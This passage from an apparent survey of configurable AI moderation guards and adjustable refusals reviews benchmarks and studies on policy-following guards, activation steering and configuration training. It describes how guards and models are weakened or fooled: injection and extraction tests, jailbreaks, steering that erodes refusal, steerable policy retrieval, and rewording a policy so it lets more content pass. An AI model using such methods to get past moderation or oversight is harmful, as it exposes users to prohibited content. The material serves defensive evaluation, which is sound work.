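| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 | 81.1 |

The policies account for most of the gain. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, training on safety data alone produced an F1 of 33.3 on DynaBench, and training on DynaBench data alone produced 75.4. But the second model was worse at recognising ordinary harms, scoring 68.0 on WildGuard's test set against 79.6 for the first. Mixing the two datasets gave scores in between, so a builder who wants a guard to follow unusual rules may have to give up a little accuracy on standard ones.

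A guard that blocked everything would score 66, which makes 73.1 less impressive. Feng and colleagues later retested DynaGuard-8B and obtained an F1 of 77.3, with a recall of 68.9% and a precision of 88.0%. These figures imply that the guard, though useful, missed 31% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of compliant content on a test built for the purpose.

In some of the dialogues, an adversarial user tries to talk the agent into breaking its rules, while in others the user is cooperative. Hoover and colleagues name jailbreak attempts in the test set as one reason for Llama Guard 3's low score, but they don't report separate results for them. The adversarial users are trying to persuade the agent, and the guard reads the transcript afterwards to judge whether the agent gave in. A good score on these dialogues therefore doesn't show how the guard would handle text written to mislead the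 guard itself.

### Does the guard use the rules in front of it?

A guard could score well on DynaBench without closely checking each rule. When Li and colleagues deleted only the violated rule in the LPG paper's rule-removal test, DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to safe in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first.

Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's training eroded its ability to reason about policies, and that it relies on the position of rules and on built-in notions of harm. However, DynaGuard flagged almost nothing when they gave it no policy, so it doesn't simply fall back on a built-in standard. It may instead connect a suspicious dialogue to whichever rules remain. It would then over-block, continuing to enforce a ban that the operator had deleted. Over-blocking is safer than under-blocking, but it is still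 worrying, because an operator can hardly trust a guard to enforce a new rule if deleting an old one doesn't change what it blocks.

LPG-4B, the team's own guard, was trained with a different list of rules for every example. It analyses the user's intent and the relevant rules in ten internal vectors instead of written sentences, then outputs only a verdict and the numbers of the broken rules. This takes 0.75 seconds on average, against 1.3 for DynaGuard-8B and 8.4 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. On GuardSet-X, a policy benchmark whose training portion LPG had seen, LPG was 96.9% accurate and DynaGuard-8B 81.7%. But on a version of DynaBench with shuffled policies and deleted rules, which tests the problem more directly, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B 71.8%. That difference is smaller than the paper's margin of error, so this test provides little evidence that LPG follows changed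 policies more faithfully.

Feng and colleagues built similar changes into AdaGuard's training data, which pairs records of agents' actions with policies of 1 to 100 rules. In some examples they changed a permission, condition or exception in the policy but kept the record, and in others they changed the agent's actions but kept the policy. They also reordered rules and added relevant ones that the agent hadn't broken. The 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard judged 89.5% of 1,000 test cases correctly and identified the exact set of broken rules in 77.1%, but it missed 17.8% of violations. With policies of 51 to 100 rules, it judged 88.4% of cases correctly and identified the exact set in 77.2%, so a guard can still work with a long policy. The long policies came with different cases from the short ones, though, so these results don't isolate the effect of length.

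| Model | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test set | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each of the two specialised guards does much better on the test that came with its own training data than on the other guard's test, where GPT-5.2, a general model, beats it. A customer's policy will be new to any guard, so a guard's score on the other guard's test is a better guide to what the customer can expect.

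### Exceptions and unfamiliar frameworks

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026, a different team from CoSA's) is the most demanding test of written policies. It has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity, and three policies for each conversation. The first policy has about 16 rules that a model can judge separately. The second has about 29, because it adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. The third has 33, all written in terms of an invented framework with fictional concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. A model passes a case only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation violates, usually five to seven.

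| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues say scores fall from the first column to the second because exceptions and conditions are difficult, but part of the fall comes from having more rules to judge. If GPT-5.5 judges each rule correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, a score of 54% on 16.1 rules gives p = 0.54^(1/16.1), or about 0.962. The same p predicts 33% on 28.7 rules. GPT-5.5 scored 35.3%, so the longer list is enough to explain its lower score. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the same calculation predicts 18%, but the model scored 2.0%, so the exceptions and conditions clearly also lowered its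 score. The invented framework lowered both models' scores by more than its length can explain.

An exact match is also a harsh standard because some labels may be wrong. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three models set the labels by majority vote. Experts reviewed a random sample and agreed with over 90% of the labels. If 1% of the labels in the second column's policies were wrong, a perfect model would match only about 75% of cases. Exact-match scores also don't measure how often a guard misses a violating conversation, because a guard that names five of six violated rules fails the test but would still block the conversation.

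The last row of the table shows a practical remedy, which is to ask about one rule at a time. When Zhang and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, and supplied the exceptions and conditions that applied to each rule, its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model seems to struggle mainly with sorting out a long policy, rather than with understanding a rule. An operator can do that sorting once, when writing the policy, but then has to pay for about 29 calls per text instead of one. This doesn't work for every guard, as DynaGuard-8B matched only 6.5% of cases even when given the rules one at a time.

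The kinds of error that Zhang and colleagues found are relevant to exploitation. When applying rules separately, models often matched a keyword without checking who was speaking, and treated statements the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own claims. When policies had exceptions, a common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it shouldn't apply. On the first-aid forum, this mistake would let gore pass as treatment. SafePyramid didn't test deliberate attempts to cause this mistake, so the error rate could be higher for hostile content.

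GPT-5.5, a general model, also declined to judge 7.9% of cases, perhaps because the material triggered its refusals. The benchmark excludes those cases from its scores, but a deployed moderation system has to handle them. If the system treats a missing verdict as "allowed", it will let through everything the model declined to judge, which may include the most harmful material.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and its base models

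OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. Both are versions of its open gpt-oss models, further trained to reason from a supplied policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model receives several policies at once and must give the right label under every one.

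| Model | All labels right |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The extra training clearly helped, since both sizes gained more than 11 points over their base models. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 47% of the time. OpenAI also warns in its guide that each added policy reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. It recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle around 10,000. SafePyramid's layered policies are much longer than recommended, which may be one reason the guard did so badly on them.

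OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. That is another reason to use a fixed classifier for a floor.

Training a model to follow a policy more closely could also make it more compliant with other text in the prompt. OpenAI's report allows a partial check, because it tests both versions of the guard on conflicting instructions and compares them with their base models. In the injection test, a user tries to make the model output a phrase that the system message forbids unless a secret condition holds. The phrase-protection tests are similar, with the prohibition in either the system message or the developer message. The other tests check whether a user can extract a password or the system message itself. Each score is the share of attempts that the model resisted.

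| Test | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Phrase protection, system over user | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Phrase protection, developer over user | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Password protection, system over user | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Password protection, developer over user | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |
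| Extraction of the system message | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

Scores got worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both improvements were in the 120b model, including a large one in resistance to extraction. The other password scores barely changed. The large declines came when the user wanted the model to output particular words. With the prohibition in the developer message, the 120b model's failures rose from 9.1% to 21.1% of attempts, and the 20b model's rose from 33.9% to 56.1%.

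This pattern should concern anyone who uses the model as a guard, because someone who writes a hostile post also wants it to produce particular words, the verdict "allowed". But OpenAI ran these tests in chat, a use it advises against, so the model had no policy to apply and no content to label. A guard told to return a single digit about a post might resist much better, or worse, and we can't tell which from these scores. The cause of the declines is also unknown. OpenAI had trained the safeguard models on conflicts between system, developer and user messages, which should have helped, and it says more research is needed.

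Until someone repeats the tests on content moderation, it makes sense for a builder to put the policy in the system message. In the table, the 20b model protected a phrase in 64.2% of attempts when the prohibition was in the system message and in only 43.9% when it was in the developer message.

### CourtGuard's results on adversarial samples

Another study found high recall on adversarial material with a written policy. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two agents debate whether a model's response breaks the policy. The system first searches the policy documents for the passages most similar to the response. One agent then argues from those passages that the response is a violation, and the other argues that it complies or is exempt. After one or two rounds, a judge scores the response from 1 to 3 for breaking the rules and from 1 to 3 for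 practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 borderline, and anything lower safe.

The adversarial test used responses that nine attack methods had elicited from language models. Three human annotators labeled the responses. CourtGuard ran on gpt-oss-20b, which is also the base of the smaller safeguard model.

| System | Recall | Miss rate | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard, one round | 0.957 | 4.3% | 10.9% |
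| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.901 | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| Single reasoning judge on gpt-oss-20b | 0.786 | 21.4% | 21.0% |

CourtGuard missed fewer than half as many violations as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b but blocked more permitted responses, and the two F1 scores were almost the same (0.904 and 0.900). An operator worried about exploitation would probably accept that trade-off. The comparison with the single judge, which had no written policy, suggests that grounding helps, but CourtGuard also makes more calls and holds a debate. JailJudge, a multi-agent system that doesn't retrieve a policy, reached a recall of 0.907 on the same base model. When CourtGuard ran on Llama-3-70B, its recall after one round was only 0.826. The written policy may well contribute to the high recall, but the base model matters a lot too.

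These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because a guard can be good at recognising harmful responses and still be poor at resisting injected instructions. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which appears in both studies, resisted only 51.2% of injection attempts in OpenAI's chat test but caught 90.1% of the harmful responses here. The attacks in CourtGuard's test had targeted the model that wrote the responses, and the guard had to recognise the resulting harm. OpenAI measured whether a user's words could override a higher-ranked instruction to the model under test. Neither study measured how often a text written to mislead the guard changes its verdict while a policy is in force, which is what an operator would most like to know.

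CourtGuard also has a risk that a fixed prompt doesn't. It retrieves the policy passages most similar to the response, so anyone who influences the response also influences which passages the agents read. On the first-aid forum, the search might return only the rule or only its exception. Suleymanov and colleagues found that a broader set of policy documents improved accuracy, but they didn't test whether an attacker could steer the search. If a policy has two rules, or even twenty, an operator can avoid the problem by including the whole policy every time.

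The same study shows that an operator can easily replace a policy. Suleymanov and colleagues swapped their safety documents for Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and tested three systems on 100 edits. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each classified 90% correctly, and plain gpt-oss-20b classified 86% correctly. With only 100 edits, the four-point gap could be due to chance, but all three did reasonably well on a policy very different from the usual list of harms.

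### The same policy in different words

Operators often reword policies to tidy the grammar, replace a term that lawyers dislike, or group scattered exceptions under one heading. These edits should not change a verdict if the policy's meaning stays the same.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with four small general models that judged records of agents' behaviour: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. One kind of rewrite changed the policy's sentence structure, another replaced words with equally strong synonyms, such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", and a third moved exceptions away from their rules into a section at the front. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite kept the same prohibitions, scope, exceptions and thresholds.

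Models sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt is identical, so the team subtracted that background rate:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after rewriting − share that change on a rerun

Rewriting the policy changed verdicts at most 9.1 percentage points more often than rerunning the same policy did. Moving the exceptions was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four models. Some of the changes were on borderline cases, where a little instability is acceptable, but between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases under rewrites that kept the policy's meaning.

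Weng and colleagues also switched between a strict and a lenient policy, which should change verdicts. Between 32% and 71% did change, nearly all in the expected direction. The smallest response to a real change was more than three times the largest excess from a cosmetic one, so the results don't support their claim that the judges respond to both with comparable strength. The verdicts do depend on the policy's content, but a cosmetic edit can still change several in a hundred, which is a lot for a service that handles millions of messages.

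A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess flips under the equivalent rewrites, so this weakness may fade as models improve. However, the smaller models did show it, and operators often choose small models for moderation because they are fast and cheap. None of the four models was a specialised guard, so the rates for DynaGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard could differ.

Someone with permission to edit the policy could also exploit this sensitivity to wording by trying several equivalent versions and keeping the one that lets the most through. A reviewer who compared the old and new documents would find the same rules in both. Weng and colleagues didn't choose their rewrites to cause harm, so 9.1% is not an upper limit on what such a person could achieve. Besides reading the edit, the reviewer should therefore also compare the model's verdicts on a fixed set of texts before and after it.

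The policy needs the same check when the model changes. Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026) gave five small general models the same instruction and items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. An operator who worded a policy to keep Llama from overflagging could find that OLMo, given the same policy, misses much of the harmful content.

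*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes to avoid the problem by removing the policy text from the decision. The system stores past cases with labels, finds those similar enough to a new text, and takes a vote among their labels. An operator changes the policy by relabelling cases. Rewording the policy can't affect the verdict because no model reads any rules, but the labels now determine the policy. Whoever supplies them can influence the verdicts, much as they could influence SafetyAnalyst's weights, and a new rule has no effect until the system has cases that illustrate it.

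For operators who stay with written policies, OpenAI's guide sensibly recommends separate sections for instructions, definitions, violations and permitted content, along with four to six short examples of borderline content. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict and sending ambiguous cases to a person. The first-aid policy would benefit most from a pair of examples, one gory post that gives real treatment advice and another that merely mentions treatment, because they show the guard where the exception ends.

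## Adjusting what the answering model itself refuses

A builder doesn't need a separate guard model if the answering model adapts its own refusals to each deployment. Such a model can also fulfil only the permitted part of a request, as with the studio's duel. But unless the builder adds another check, one mistake by the model lets prohibited content reach the user. Researchers have made refusals adjustable by training models to follow written configurations and by altering a model's internal state while it runs.

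### Training a model to follow configurations

CoSAlign, the training method in Zhang and colleagues' CoSA framework, needs many examples in which the right response depends on the configuration. Few such examples exist, so the team generated them. It sorted its training prompts into eight risk categories, such as violence and privacy violations. A configuration can allow or forbid each category, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The team expressed each combination with ten hand-written templates, producing 2,560 different configuration texts.

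The team paired each prompt with four configurations. For a prompt that involves violence and theft, the first might allow nothing, the second might allow only violence, the third might allow violence, theft and privacy violations, and the fourth might allow violence and verbal abuse. Only the third permits a full answer, since it covers both violence and theft. The model therefore can't learn the right response from the prompt alone.

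GPT-4o and a copy of it that the team had fine-tuned to stop refusing then wrote several answers to each prompt. A GPT-4o judge listed the risks in each answer, and the team computed an error score:

error = 0.1 × (allowed risks in the answer) + 3 × (forbidden risks in the answer) + 1 if the answer doesn't address the request

Suppose the configuration allows violence but not theft. Lower scores are better: an answer that contains only violence scores 0.1, a refusal scores 1, and an answer that contains both violence and theft scores 3.1. Even eight allowed risks would add only 0.8, so a permitted answer always beats a refusal, and a refusal always beats an answer with a forbidden risk. Training uses only which of two answers is better, so the exact numbers matter only because they produce this order.

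In training, the model first learns to imitate the better answer in each pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes that answer more likely relative to the worse one. The team used 122,000 pairs and kept three categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of training so that they could later test the model on unfamiliar kinds of configurations.

### Scoring helpfulness and obedience together

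The CoSA-Score multiplies two judgements of each response and averages the products:

CoSA-Score = average of h × f

Here h is helpfulness from 0 to 1, and f is +1 if the response follows the configuration and −1 if it doesn't. (The paper's formula doesn't divide by the number of prompts, but the reported scores are averages.) Three invented responses under the game studio's rules show how the scoring works.

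| Response | h | f | h × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a bloody duel, as the rules allow | 1.0 | +1 | +1.0 |
| Refuses to write a threat, which the rules allow | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Writes a scene with a severed hand | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |

The average is 0.2 / 3, or about 0.07. A model that refused everything would score 0.

The score adds as much for a good answer as it subtracts for an equally helpful violation, so a model can score well while often breaking the rules. After training only to imitate the better answers, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from 2024, scored 0.238 but gave helpful, rule-breaking answers to 17.2% of prompts. Without that training, but with five worked examples in its prompt, it scored 0.217 and broke the rules on 1.8%. An operator worried about exploitation would probably prefer the second version. In the training data, answers with a forbidden risk rank below refusals,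 but the evaluation doesn't penalize them strongly enough relative to refusals.

### What the extra control cost

Zhang and colleagues tested the fully trained model on 3,200 prompts under eight configurations, three of which allowed categories it had not learned to unlock. They compared it with the original model, which received the configuration as an instruction without examples.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Helpful and safe, seen configurations | Helpful but unsafe, seen | Helpful and safe, unseen | Helpful but unsafe, unseen |
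|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration in the prompt only | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| After CoSAlign | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| After CoSAlign, with a filter | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

"Safe" here means the answer follows the configuration. Useful answers and violations both more than doubled. Violations hardly changed as a share of all helpful answers, from 7.8% to 9.1% under seen configurations and from 16.5% to 15.7% under unseen ones. CoSAlign seems to have made the model much more willing to answer, but not much better at avoiding violations when it does.

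These percentages also understate the miss rate, because they include prompts that contained only permitted requests. Under the seen configurations, 62% of prompts contained a request for at least partly forbidden content. If all the violations came from those prompts, the model's miss rate on them rose from about 3% to 8%. The same calculation for unseen configurations gives a rise from about 5% to 13%.

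The filter in the last row uses the same model to judge its own answers. It halved the violations under unseen configurations, but about three-quarters of the helpful answers it removed under seen configurations, and 61% under unseen ones, had followed the rules. A better judge would keep more of these rule-following answers, but the builder would then be running a separate policy-reading guard again.

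Zhang and colleagues noticed that when a configuration forbade one of the three held-out categories, the model was less likely to produce it than to produce a forbidden category it had learned to unlock. Teaching a model to permit a category may therefore make it more likely to produce that category when it is forbidden. The evidence is only suggestive, because some categories may be easier to avoid than others.

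The model's average score on four general safety benchmarks hardly changed, with a gain on one and slight losses on two. But the team ran those tests with the system message "You are a helpful assistant", which doesn't loosen any restrictions, so the scores don't show how the model behaves once a customer has permitted violent content.

On CoSApien, the team's hand-written benchmark, the trained model gave helpful and safe answers to 77.0% of prompts and unsafe answers to 8.0%. The comparison model gave helpful and safe answers to 64.5% and unsafe answers to 23.5%, but it was a version of Llama with less safety training, which makes the improvement look larger. One person judged all the answers, and with only 200 prompts, the trained model's true rate of unsafe answers could plausibly be from 5% to 13%.

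Zhang and colleagues describe no tests with jailbreaks or other disguised requests, though many of the prompts were openly harmful and some came from earlier attempts to provoke bad answers. The 8% miss rate therefore applies to undisguised requests, and people trying to deceive the model would probably get past it more often.

### Adding a direction to the model's internal state

Activation steering changes refusals without any written rules. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Researchers record the activations for examples that the model refuses and examples that it answers, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction associated with refusal. They can then add a multiple of it while the model runs:

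h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of numbers and α is the strength. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses this form, with a positive α pushing the model towards refusal and a negative α pushing it towards compliance. Whoever runs the model can change α between requests, so it works much like a threshold.

People have used this to reduce over-refusal, for example when a model won't explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. But it could also be dangerous. Suppose, in a simplified, invented case, that a model refuses whenever the refusal part of its activations is above 3, and an operator subtracts 1 from that value on every request. The model would then answer a harmful request that originally measured 3.5.

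| Request | Before | Result | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 5.0 | Refused | 4.0 | Refused |
| Harmful but disguised | 3.4 | Refused | 2.4 | Answered |
| Harmless but alarming | 3.2 | Refused | 2.2 | Answered |

The change fixes the false refusal but does damage that would show up only in a test with disguised requests, not in one with openly harmful requests.

### Fewer false refusals, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

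In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) ran this kind of test on four open models from 2024, using five methods of finding a steering direction to make the models refuse fewer harmless requests. In the main experiment, they also tried to preserve refusals of harmful requests with all five methods. For four methods, they added examples of such refusals to the training data, and for the fifth, they removed the part of the direction that overlaps with justified refusal.

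They then measured how often each model answered harmless requests that sound harmful, and how safely it responded to openly harmful ones. For the hostile test, they put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 cases. Llama Guard 2, an older guard model, judged the responses. The table gives each unsteered model's score out of 100, with the range of changes across the five methods in brackets.

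| Model | Answers to harmless requests | Safety on openly harmful requests | Safety on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

Every method weakened every model against jailbreaks, while safety on openly harmful requests mostly stayed close to where it was. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B's jailbreak score fell from 55 to 25 in return for ten more points on harmless requests. (Goyal and Daumé's text describes the falls for this model as 35% to 55%, which is relative to the starting score.)

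This is the clearest evidence so far that loosening a setting can make a model easier to exploit than the operator intended. The operator only wanted more answers to harmless requests, and the harmful requests were the same before and after the change. The result held across five methods, so it is unlikely to come from one badly chosen direction.

The attempts to preserve justified refusals made surprisingly little difference. Without them, Llama 3.1 8B lost 27 to 32 points on jailbreaks. The examples meant to protect refusals were openly harmful requests, so they probably did little to preserve refusals of disguised ones. When Goyal and Daumé plotted the models' activations, harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak lay close to harmless requests. Pushing the model to answer requests that look harmless would then also make it more likely to answer the jailbreaks. The plots show only two dimensions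 out of thousands, so they support this explanation but don't prove it.

The study covers only one use of steering and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current frontier models is unknown. Three of the models were already fairly easy to jailbreak without steering. An operator would still need to run the same comparison on a newer model before assuming it is immune.

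### Side effects of directions that have nothing to do with refusal

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who steers a model for an ordinary purpose and an attacker who can't change the steering. The attacker can only send prompts, read the answers and revise the prompts. The team steered three older open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B) either to comply more often or to answer in JSON, and built both steering directions from harmless examples.

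The steering worked as intended. For instance, Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and its rate of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%. But both directions made the models easier to attack, and in some cases attacks on the steered models succeeded nearly 99% of the time. Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering makes a model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal, and that once it has begun to comply it tends to continue. Llama 3 had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering, so reducing its refusals added this risk for almost no benefit. The JSON result matters even more for developers, because they might not think to run a safety test after changing an output format.

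*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a broader audit by Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), found that steering can make attacks either more or less successful. The team steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, and tried two simple attacks on each model. Depending on the trait, the success rate rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50. Without an attack, the rate usually changed by less than 15 points. Across the four sizes of Qwen tested, the larger models generally shifted more than the smallest.

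The overlap between a trait's direction and the refusal direction predicted these shifts well in five of the six models, where it explained at least 85% of the variation between traits under one of the attacks. In the smallest model, it explained almost none. Directions that opposed refusal made attacks easier, and those that reinforced it made attacks harder. The team also tested two traits on harmless requests, and found that the one that opposed refusal reduced false refusals while the one that reinforced it increased them.

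The obvious fix is to remove the part of a direction that overlaps with refusal. When Li and colleagues did this, the average shift in attack success fell by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the removed part. Because most of the side effect remains, a builder can't rely on this fix to maintain a minimum level of refusal.

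### Setting the strength too high

Early work mostly steered models to refuse more. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token. The team found a feature that was active during refusals and held it at a fixed value throughout each answer.

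| | No steering | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| Success of attacks over several turns | 56% | 43% | 33% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 69% | 59% | 36% |

Raising the steering value from 10 to 12 improved the model's score on harmful prompts by five points but lowered it by 28 points on harmless prompts and 23 on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. The model never refused a benchmark question, so over-refusal doesn't obviously explain the lost accuracy. Steering damaged abilities that seem unrelated to safety.

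A plain system prompt instructing the model to consider safety was a strong alternative. It raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts to only 70%, but it reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 29% and lowered the MMLU score by less than a point.

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tried to prevent this damage with KL-then-steer. They trained Llama 2 7B so that its answers to harmless requests stayed nearly the same whether or not they steered it. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. Their best version cut successful jailbreaks by 44% and lost only 1.5% on a test of conversational quality. The original model had resisted about 80% of manual jailbreaks, so roughly one attack in nine still succeeded. The team states that steering doesn't bring the rate of dangerous answers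 close to zero.

Later methods try to steer more selectively. *SAFESTEER* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) computed a separate direction for each category of harm, partly so that a crime game could allow criminal content while restricting other categories. In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, the rate of unsafe responses about physical harm fell from 80% to zero, but the helpfulness score also fell, from 1.07 to 0.50, and the answers became less coherent. Using general harmless text to compute the direction preserved more helpfulness and coherence. One direction per category is still as coarse a control as SafetyAnalyst's one weight per category.

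Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, adjust the steering strength for each token. A small classifier at each layer scores how much the token resembles unwanted content, from 0 to 1, and the method applies that fraction of the full change. They report a better balance between reducing toxic text and preserving quality than several earlier selective methods. In a moderation system, however, attackers could try to fool the classifier. If an operator uses such a method to increase refusals, a disguised request might get no steering and meet only the model's ordinary defences. If the operator uses it to reduce over-refusal, a harmful request disguised as the kind of harmless request the model tends to refuse could be steered fully towards compliance.

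### What a reviewer can check

A written configuration is much easier to audit. A reviewer can see which content it permits, compare it with an earlier version and object to a single sentence. If the permission for violence is too broad, someone can narrow it without changing the privacy rules. The configuration shows what the operator asked for, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will obey.

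With steering, the reviewer sees a direction (a list of thousands of numbers), a strength and a label such as "JSON format". The label describes the direction's purpose and may not indicate its effect on refusals. Given Li and colleagues' results, comparing the direction with the model's refusal direction is an easy way to find suspicious cases, but it shouldn't replace a behavioural test, even when it finds nothing suspicious. The reviewer also needs a record of which direction, layer and strength were used, since changing any of them can change the verdicts.

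One advantage of steering is that text in a user's message can't change the steering strength α if the software keeps that number on the server, whereas a written configuration reaches the model in the same prompt as the message. But Xiong and colleagues' attackers had no access to the steering, so protecting α doesn't help if the developer chose a bad value. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model normally don't have, so a written configuration is the realistic option for them.

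If the steering strength is too low, the original problem remains, whether that is harmful answers or false refusals. Too much steering towards refusal makes the model useless in ways that customers will soon notice and report. Excessive steering towards compliance can look like an improvement, because customers get more answers and the people exploiting the weakened refusals won't complain.

The usual way of choosing the strength can miss this. Goyal and Daumé picked the value that gave the largest gap between the share of harmless requests answered and the share of openly harmful requests answered. In this invented example, that rule chooses the most dangerous setting:

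| Strength towards compliance | Harmless requests answered | Openly harmful requests answered | Gap | Disguised harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 3% | 77 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 3% | 82 | 12% |
| 1 | 92% | 3% | 89 | 20% |
| 2 | 95% | 4% | 91 | 35% |

An operator who tolerates a miss rate of at most 15% on disguised requests would choose a strength of 0.5 and accept more false refusals. Goyal and Daumé warn that a strength tuned on known jailbreaks may not work against new ones, so the operator should reserve some kinds of attack for the final test.

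## Testing steerability and robustness together

Published tests usually change the setting and use ordinary content, or keep one setting and attack the system. Neither approach tells a builder whether a looser setting makes the system easier to fool. To find out, a builder can run both kinds of test on the same content, in this order:

1. Fix the floor.
2. Choose settings across the range that customers may use.
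3. Label every item separately for each setting.
4. Run ordinary and adversarial versions of the items under each setting.
5. Attempt to change the setting without authorisation.

### The floor and the settings

The floor comes first because it determines which items the system must block under every setting. A builder who defines it after seeing the results may be tempted to include only the items the system caught.

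Writing the floor once is also safer than repeating it in every policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes seven nudity policies for an image guard. Six ban any sexualised image of a minor, but the seventh, for medical reference material, exempts medical and educational images. The exception may be reasonable, but a reader could wrongly assume that all seven policies share an absolute ban.

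How many settings to test depends on the kind of control. With a threshold, the miss rates at the strictest and loosest permitted values bound the miss rate at any value in between, on a fixed set of items. Eight category switches give 256 combinations, and SafetyAnalyst's 28 weights would give about 268 million even if each could take only its lowest or highest value. A builder can instead test the settings customers use, each switch or weight moved to its loosest value on its own, and a random sample of other combinations. Written policies have no loosest value, so the test should use real customer policies and the edits customers are likely to make, such as adding an exception.

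Testing a setting that permits everything is also useful, even though no customer may choose it. The results show how well the floor holds if someone gains control of the steering channel.

### Labelling items for each setting

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which prohibits even a picture of a couple embracing. If a tester switched the guard to the most permissive policy but kept the strictest policy's labels, a perfect guard would allow every image and the tester would record a miss rate of 100%. With the most permissive policy's labels, no image is a violation, so the tester can measure only over-blocking.

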